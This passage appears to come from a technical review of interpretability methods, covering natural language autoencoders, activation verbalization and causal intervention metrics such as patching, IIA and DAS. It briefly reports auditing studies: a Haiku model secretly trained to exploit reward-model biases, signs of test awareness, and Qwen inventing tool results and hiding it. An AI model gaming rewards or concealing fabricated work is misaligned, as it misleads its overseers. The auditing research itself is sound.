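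A description affects the score only through the vector that the rebuilding model produces from it, so a true description and a false one that lead to the same vector get the same score. Training can therefore favour true descriptions only where they happen to produce better vectors.

In the deletion test, false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld say we'd expect this if the rebuilding model works better with claims closer to the topic. The test deleted only claims about the input, so it provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasoning.

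They accept that the edited descriptions changed the model's behaviour, but attribute the evidence to the steering rather than the reconstruction score. They also favour a weaker reading of the number experiment, in which the added direction might act like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The result would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it holds a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

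This objection shows that explained variance isn't evidence that the descriptions are true. It is weaker against the case studies, where the descriptions led to predictions that could have been wrong. The Russian example is especially persuasive because the team looked for a specific fault in the training data and found it. But these checks support particular claims and don't establish that other descriptions from the same NLA are true.

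The gap matters most for hidden beliefs. The descriptions showed more signs of test awareness when the input was more test-like, but Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would vary in the same way. Testing real requests that happen to look artificial would help separate these explanations. The usual advice is to treat descriptions as hypotheses and verify them by other means, but this is hardest to do for hidden beliefs. Šekrst and Geld also worry that readers will take the descriptions as testimony, partly because of Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

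### Whose knowledge a description contains

A describing model is itself a language model, so it might recover only the topic from an activation and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, which first appeared in 2025, before NLAs. They use "privileged information" to mean information that is available from a model's internal states but not from its input or from prompting it.

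Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Li and colleagues compared these two earlier methods with a baseline that got the original text and the question but no activations. They used a common benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64 percent and Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68 percent, LIT 61 percent and Patchscopes 27 percent. Good results on this benchmark therefore don't show that a method has learned anything from the activations beyond the input text.

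A stricter test used a target model trained on biographies of invented people, with made-up attributes such as country of origin. The target learned these facts, but the describing model had never seen them. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that only the describing model had learned the invented facts. A faithful description of the target's knowledge should have contained none of them, yet LIT gave the "correct" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because the describing model had learned at most ten possible values for each attribute. Even so, the results suggest that descriptions can draw on the describing model's own knowledge rather than the target's.

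These results don't automatically apply to NLAs, which learn from reconstruction rather than from questions. But an NLA's describing model begins as a copy of its target, so the two share almost all their knowledge. This makes one of the main successes of NLAs harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that developers had secretly trained to exploit biases in its reward system. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of those biases. With an NLA, the agent could discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data, and some of the NLA's descriptions named the study.

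The NLA's training data didn't mention the study, but its describing model started as a copy of the altered Haiku and so had learned about it. The activation may have supplied only a cue. The activation did matter to some extent, because NLAs that read a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward system behind them. The discovery is useful to an investigator wherever the knowledge came from, but it is weaker evidence of what one activation contains.

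Bazzani and Mossing's results are more encouraging. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tested, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. The descriptions thus conveyed information that the model couldn't reliably report from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so a stronger model might not need the NLA.

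### When reconstruction improves and descriptions get worse

Bazzani and Mossing designed further tests around problems that auditors face. In one, Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct answer, then another question with a square beside a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the description whether the square had caused the error. The researchers checked the judge's decision by rerunning the question without the square. Another test used office tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken. The researchers kept the cases where Qwen made up a result and concealed having done so, and looked for descriptions that revealed this, such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts produced the same finding only about 1 percent of the time.

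They tracked these and other scores over 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for identifying a book's historical period and for naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer the model had given without written working. Scores for the misleading square and the blogger's age levelled off.

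Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some details are more useful to an auditor than for reconstruction. As training continues, descriptions may replace those details with others that improve reconstruction, such as quotations from the text. Other information may be missing from the activations, which could explain why some scores stopped improving. Descriptions that explained more variance weren't reliably more useful, even within a single training run.

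The researchers also tried rewarding accuracy directly. For 50 more training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and several possible continuations and scored it from 1 to 9, and this score became part of the reward. The share of accurate claims about the text rose substantially. Most other results stayed about the same, but the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

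Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions too vague. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the standard NLA invented links to Berkeley and Loyola. The version trained for accuracy avoided those errors by saying little more than that the event probably took place at a university. Bazzani and Mossing therefore used the reward only briefly at the end of training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also tries to reduce false claims, using preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour better outputs over worse ones.

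The accuracy reward can't resolve Šekrst and Geld's objection. The judge was instructed to give no credit or penalty for claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so a description could become more accurate about the text and still be wrong about the model.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A description that explains why a model did something should help someone predict when the model would have acted differently. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a test around this idea in *Would this change your answer?* They collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and had an AI agent investigate each case by editing the prompt and sampling 30 new responses per edit.

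In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplied a random number by max and added min, so the inputs 10 and 2 gave values from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

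A second AI system, the predictor, then read the original conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Edits counted as effective if they changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if they changed it by at most 15. Some predictors could also consult an NLA, SAE features with written labels, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

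The scores below are for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the probability that the predictor rated a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
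| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Giving Opus more tool calls or more token positions made no difference. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar.

The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but they almost never connected the two. A separate AI judge reviewed the descriptions that the predictor had consulted for 479 effective edits, and found that they explicitly stated the cause in only three cases, or 0.6 percent. Sometimes the descriptions misled the predictor. In a request about Twitch, a streaming site, Gemma supplied the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default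 would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much NLAs had contributed to four of the published case studies, including the Russian answers and the rabbit rhyme. They gave two Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared. For every case and model, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. These cases are therefore weak evidence that NLAs lead investigators to ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had, though the NLA may still have helped the original team choose between explanations.

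These results are consistent with the success with the secretly trained Haiku. Training a model to have an unusual habit can leave traces that stand out because nothing in the prompt accounts for them. In ordinary conversations, the cause is usually already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part mattered. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether that information is missing from the activations or present in a form that current tools fail to report. They did not let predictors change the prompt or the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment whose result the predictors had to forecast.

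## How intervention effects are measured

Interventions test whether a model uses what an interpretation describes, but the score depends on how the researcher changes the activation, how they measure the output and what they compare the result with.

### Four ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention removes a component, such as an attention head, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. If the model then fails at a task, this suggests the component was necessary for it. But later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use, so the failure might come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average to zero, but generally recommend replacing the output with one from another prompt.

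In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt and save an activation, then run it on another prompt and overwrite the same activation with the saved one. One of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are English statements about where a landmark is, so the patch tests only for information that depends on the landmark. It will miss any component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that makes the model answer with a city.

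The Colosseum prompt is the clean prompt, and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore that answer. The two tests can give different results. If the model needs both components A and B to answer "Rome", corrupting either one changes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who tests components one at a time, in only one direction, can therefore miss important ones.

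Another option is to add a multiple of a direction v to the activation x, giving x + αv. If the model then writes in French, adding v is sufficient to produce French. But the model may not normally use v to produce French, because a large α can push the activation further than any text would.

The most selective intervention swaps only the part of an activation that supposedly carries a variable:

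new x = P x_source + (I − P) x_base

Here x_base comes from the prompt the model is processing and x_source from another prompt. P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. For example, if the first of two numbers encodes the variable, a swap with base (2, 5) and source (7, 1) gives (7, 5). If the answer changes as predicted, the old value was necessary for the old answer, and the new value is sufficient for the new answer when the rest of the activation stays the same.

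### Turning an effect into a number

A common measure of the model's preference is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" (its score before conversion into a probability) minus the logit of "Paris". This equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3 makes "Rome" about 20 times as probable as "Paris". Researchers often rescale the effect of a patch as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

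Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after a clean activation replaces a corrupted one. Recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean result scores 1. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. When the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unreliable.

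The same patch can look different under other measures. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Rome" is 95 percent in the clean run, 27 percent in the corrupted run and 88 percent after the patch. The patch raises the log probability of "Rome" by 1.19, and the gap between the corrupted and clean runs is 1.26, so the recovery is 0.94.

The share of answers flipped is easier to understand but doesn't show how large each effect is. The patch in the example counts as a success because it turns a negative difference into a positive one. A patch that reached only 0.1 would count just as much, while one that reached −0.1 would count as a failure, even though their recoveries are close, at 0.28 and 0.23.

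*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the logit difference between two answers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains that this cancels the influence of components that promote both answers equally. But the logit difference doesn't measure changes in other tokens' logits, so a patch could make "banana" the most likely answer and leave the difference between "Rome" and "Paris" at 3. KL divergence would register the change because it compares the full output distributions.

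### Interchange intervention accuracy

A large effect shows that an activation matters, but not that it carries a particular variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares the model's output after a swap with the output that the interpretation predicts:

IIA = average over pairs (b, s) of 1[M(b, S ← s) = A(b, S ← s)]

M is the model, A is the algorithm that supposedly describes it, b is the base input, and s is the source input. The arrow means that the variable S takes the value it has on s while everything else comes from b. The expression 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

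In the earlier addition example, the model supposedly computes S = a + b and then S + c. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). The algorithm takes S = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, so it outputs 12. The researcher swaps the directions that supposedly carry S and checks whether the model also outputs 12. An answer of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, 15 would suggest it transferred the whole sum, and 9 would suggest it transferred only one of the three numbers. If the model gives the predicted answer for 170 of 200 pairs, IIA is 0.85.

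The score depends on which pairs of inputs are used. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 7) have the same S, so swapping S between them doesn't change the algorithm's answer, and a swap that has no effect on the model counts as a success. A test with many such pairs would give a high score to directions that the model ignores.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places IIA within a general theory. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the algorithm. IIA measures how often the outputs of the network and the algorithm agree when the interventions are swaps. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA measures only how often the two give the same ordinary outputs, which is much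 weaker evidence.

### Learning which directions to swap

Researchers using IIA once had to guess which neurons carried each variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how guessing can fail in a tiny network that reports whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. The network's middle layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of the layer's two values mixes both inputs. The network answers "yes" if the sum of these values is more than 1.8.

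With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first input's value should change the answer from "no" to "yes". The middle layer holds (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "no". If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first number and rotate again, we get 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network answers "yes".

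Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the network's weights fixed and learns such a rotation by gradient descent, making the outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as closely as possible. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied it to a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. The proposed algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while the best alignment with whole neurons reached 0.73. These scores are for the pairs used in training, so they may overstate how well the alignment generalises.

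Even a perfect IIA may not show what the directions represent. In a second experiment, the language model BERT predicted whether one sentence followed from another that differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, for a variable that records whether one word entails the other. But Geiger, Wu and colleagues could split those directions into two sets, one for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT seems to have stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave a score of about 0.5, no better than chance, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

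### Changes that should make no difference

The test in *Causal Scrubbing*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, checks the opposite kind of prediction. It treats an interpretation as a claim about which activations can be replaced without affecting the model's behaviour. In the addition example, S is 3 for both (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 7), so replacing the activation that carries S for the first input with the one for the second should leave the answer at 6.

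That alone would be weak evidence, because an activation that doesn't affect the output would pass too. Causal scrubbing also replaces everything that the interpretation treats as irrelevant, using activations from random inputs. If the model actually carries S somewhere else, these replacements destroy it and the answer changes. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose the replacements, so it never tests whether changing S has the same effect in the algorithm as in the network.

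### Leaving other things alone

An intervention can have the predicted effect and also change much else. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test for this with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose some directions supposedly carry a city's continent. Swapping them from a prompt about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". RAVEL scores the two requirements separately and averages them:

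Cause = share of questions about the target attribute whose answer changes to the source's value

Iso = share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An intervention that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, for a Disentangle score of 0.5. One that replaces every attribute of Paris with Tokyo's has a Cause of 1 and an Iso near 0, so it also scores about 0.5. A score of 0.6 is therefore only about 0.1 higher than either of these interventions gets.

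A perfect score may be impossible because a model might not store attributes separately. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so the model may be unable to represent Paris as being in Japan but still in Europe. Huang and colleagues treat such a failure as potentially informative about the model. When they trained DAS to change one attribute and preserve the others, it outperformed all the other methods they tested on Llama 2 7B.

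### Comparison with random directions and arbitrary answers

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used 29 grammatical tasks to compare ways of finding a direction. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They swapped the activation along a single direction and measured the effect as

log [p(is)/p(are) before × p(are)/p(is) after]

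If the model favours "is" by 9 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 4 to 1 after it, the effect is log 36 ≈ 3.6.

DAS trains on the model's outputs, so it might find directions that force a desired answer without revealing how the model normally produces it. To measure this, Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with arbitrary answers. Where a task called for "he" or "she", for instance, they trained the method to produce "dog" or "give". Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the arbitrary one. These are the averages for Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the comparison:

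| Source of the direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between average activations | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but probes were more selective, so much of DAS's advantage seems to come from its access to the outputs during training. Selectivity can exceed the effect because some effects on the arbitrary task were negative.

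A random direction is an easy baseline to beat because swapping along it barely changes the activation. If the base and source activations are a distance L apart in 4,096 dimensions, a swap along a random direction typically moves the base by only about L/64, while a swap along a learned direction can move it much further. A fairer test would also compare the learned edit with random edits of the same length.

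### Success and coherence

A strong enough intervention can make a model mention almost anything, but it may also make the rest of the text incoherent. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured both effects. They tried to make four language models mention ten topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, in response to open-ended prompts. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic appeared in the output. Another language model rated each text's coherence, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94). To compare edits across methods, they divided the length of each change to an activation by the length of the original activation, ‖new x − x‖/‖x‖.

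Stronger edits succeeded more often until the text broke down into repetition. One method made a model say its favourite song was "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" and then keep repeating the word. The most effective interventions used the logit lens, which reads an activation as scores for output tokens, and the tuned lens, which adds a learned transformation. The logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent, while keeping coherence within one point of normal. SAE features, probes and steering vectors (directions calculated from contrasting examples) did worse. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than any of these interventions.

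The probes had classified all their training and test sentences correctly, so accurate classification did not guarantee effective control. However, the comparison favours the two lenses because their features correspond to output tokens, and an intervention counted as successful if the model produced a particular word.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Differences in tasks, models and scores had made it hard to compare methods across papers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark with two parts. One part tests methods for finding a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that performs a task. The researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt and calculate

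f = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

where each term is a logit difference and "empty" means that they have replaced every component. This has the same form as recovery. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −1 and the proposed circuit 4, then f is 1.25. That can happen when a circuit leaves out components that suppress the correct answer.

Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform better, even if they outperform the model. The area between the curve and 1 grows with any departure from the model's behaviour, so it is the better measure of faithfulness. On this measure, where 0 is ideal, random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, and the best method overall scored between 0.00 and 0.22. This method uses gradients to estimate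 the effect of patching each connection, which is much faster than patching them one by one.

Exact patching didn't always do better. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked a true connection above a false one only 28 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for random rankings. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. They also point out that testing connections separately may not predict what happens when several change together, as in the example with components A and B.

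The other part of the benchmark tests methods for locating a variable, mostly using IIA. One hypothesis is that models add two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The results below are percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Two of the variables are the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

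| What the method swaps | Position, simple questions | Position, science questions | Carried one | City's continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected columns of the activation | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| The whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

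DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it trains its directions on the score itself. SAE features were generally no better than the activation's ordinary columns. For the city's continent, swapping the whole activation scored close to the 50 percent expected from RAVEL's formula, because the answers to half the questions should change and the other half should not.

Llama showed only faint signs of a variable for the carried one, and Gemma 2 2B was at chance. These results are hard to interpret because a low IIA could mean either that the models don't use such a variable or that they represent it in a form these methods can't isolate.

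### Using the model's own answers

Mueller and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered incorrectly, so their benchmark doesn't show whether an interpretation accounts for the model's mistakes. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) offer a way to include these questions. They observe that IIA depends only on the algorithm's output after a swap, not on its steps, so a researcher doesn't need to write the whole algorithm.

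The researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change the model's answer. Suppose the base question has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the second option, C, is correct. In the source question, the fourth option is correct. If the swap transfers the position, the model's answer to the base question should change from C to A. During training, the target comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the source question's options, even if its most probable answer is wrong.

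With the same data and amount of training, this method performed about as well as DAS on the benchmark's multiple-choice tasks. It did worse on RAVEL, where the model's probabilities were spread over many answers. Muratore and Mathis added a baseline that swaps the same number of random directions. This baseline scored 33 percent for the position of the correct option and 26 percent for the carried 1, so the scores in the table should not be compared with a chance level of zero.

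Their experiment on science questions shows how the choice of training target affects faithfulness. Gemma 2 2B answered about 80 percent of the training questions correctly. Directions trained on the model's own probabilities were more faithful than directions trained on the correct answers, because they reproduced its mistakes more often. On 111 test pairs for which the model got the source question wrong, they transferred its wrong answer 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for directions trained on the correct answers. The benchmark's usual score rewards correct answers, so it ranked the directions trained on the model's probabilities slightly lower, at 70.0 percent compared with 71.5 percent.

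High scores also depended on the format of the questions. Muratore and Mathis took directions learned from questions with lettered options and tested them on questions with numbered options. Swapping from a numbered question into a lettered one worked on at least 92 percent of pairs. Swapping from a lettered question into a numbered one worked on fewer than half, although the model answered 95 percent of numbered questions correctly. The model evidently doesn't rely on those directions alone when the options are numbered.

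Muratore and Mathis then trained a small controller to edit the activation so that the model would give a requested answer, without using a source prompt. When the edit targeted the position of the correct option, the model gave the requested answer 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 34.2 percent when the controller could use only the same number of random directions. When it targeted the carried 1, the controller succeeded 63.7 percent of the time, while swapping from a real prompt succeeded 50.8 percent of the time, with chance at 50 percent. They caution that even a successful swap doesn't show that these directions are the only ones that would work, or that they affect the output through the intended variable.

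## When a successful intervention does not confirm the interpretation

A swap can produce the predicted answer every time even if the interpretation is wrong. The edit may work through a route that the model does not otherwise use, or the alignment map may compute the answer itself. Failed interventions are ambiguous too, because other components can compensate for the one a researcher removes.

### An edit that opens an unused route

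*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains one such failure with a network that copies its input. Given x, the middle layer is h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ passes x to the output, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂, which could affect it, is always 0.

Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves h₃ unchanged. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the middle layers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the swap gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction carried the input. But the inputs differ along this direction only because of h₁, which does not affect the output, and the swap moved that difference into h₂. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would still be perfect, even though no real input gives h₂ a value of 2.

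Transformers have many directions like h₁. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so there are at least 2,304 independent directions along which changing its activations has no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the task where GPT-2 Small must work out that John gave the drink to Mary. The model uses the order of the names to choose between them, and earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to that choice. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction for name order in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, with how often the answer changed in brackets. A reduction above 100 percent means the swap reversed the model's preference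 on average.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the usable part of that direction | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Whole activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The usable part of the MLP direction is what remains after removing everything the MLP's output weights ignore. For the residual stream direction, the usable part is what can reach three attention heads known to choose the name. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when reduced to its usable part, even though the removed part can't influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP activation didn't help at all. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the success of such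 a direction needn't reflect anything the layer had learned.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL with directions that changed which facts the model gave, for instance making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They also showed that a popular way of editing facts in a model's weights is nearly equivalent to intervening along one direction. This may explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

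### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that included the developers of DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check on the usable part can reject a correct direction. In the copying network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), and its usable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

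This result depends on leaving the usable part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one weakens Wu and colleagues' point, although they say it would strengthen it. The output becomes 5, so the correct direction passes, but the misleading direction also passes because its usable part points the same way. The copying network therefore can't show that the check works. A real MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one, so different directions can have different usable parts.

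Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2 percent of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. They point out that the logit difference can halve when the probability of the right name falls only from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. That example is less relevant here, because GPT-2 initially favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Cutting that logit difference by 46.7 percent leaves odds of about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for a layer that is thought to play no part. Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may have learned only to return the other answer.

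The deeper disagreement is about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as real features of a distributed representation. They note that the copying network can be read as computing x − x + x, with two parts that cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the copying network's middle layer makes the misleading direction look like the correct one. But they think it unlikely that the MLP in GPT-2 similarly contains two signals about name order that normally cancel. They argue that almost any MLP between two communicating components should contain a direction like the misleading one, whether or not it helps with the task, and the experiment with random weights supports this argument.

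In practice, the two groups largely agree on where to search. Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast, with an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because information from earlier components can't bypass it at that token, and then checking which components write to the direction and read from it.

### How far edited activations stray

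The problem also arises outside MLPs. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some swap of this kind must leave the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution: DAS, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and adding the difference between two average activations.

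A shift in activations may be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues built a small network by hand and added the average difference between classes A and B to one class B activation. The network's answer became A, but the change came through a unit that is inactive for every natural activation of either class. They also show how an edit can appear to work in one context and produce a third, unrelated answer in another.

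How an edit makes the model answer A is irrelevant if a researcher claims only that the edit has this effect, but it is crucial if the claim is about how the model normally arrives at A.

Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In an artificial task, training on this penalty alone reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99 percent. Alignments that kept edited activations closer to natural ones also transferred better to new classes. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering IIA. The penalty lowers the risk of harmful shifts but doesn't remove it, since even a small shift can activate a silent unit, and there is still no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless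 ones.

### What replaces the removed part

A circuit's score can depend heavily on what researchers put in place of the activations outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the published GPT-2 circuit for the John and Mary task. The original study had replaced the outputs of outside components with averages, and the circuit retained 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied three choices:

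- whether to replace a component's whole output or only individual connections between components;
- whether to use an average activation or one from another prompt;
- whether to treat each token position separately.

Some combinations scored above 100 percent and others below 0. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with individual connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100 percent.

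The score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80 percent. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 50 and 200 percent, which average to 125 percent. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit. Scores on a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matches the model on average can still differ from it on many individual prompts.

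The replacement partly defines the task, so these are not just measurement errors. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every text. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its contents with those from another text changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the correct circuit only when the replacement is zero. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly when both the methods and the answer key used replacements from other texts, connection by connection.

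In sentences about John and Mary, replacing activations with zeros also removes the information that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so it tests only how the model picks the name. Either choice is acceptable, but a score means little unless the researcher states which one was used.

Other circuits also have extreme scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. The first circuit's logit difference was more than three times the full model's. Neither circuit comes close to reproducing its model's behaviour.

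### When other components compensate

A small effect is also weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later head adds nothing while the first is active. If a researcher removes the first head, the later head becomes active and adds 2.5. The logit difference falls by only 0.5, although the first head normally supplies the full 3.

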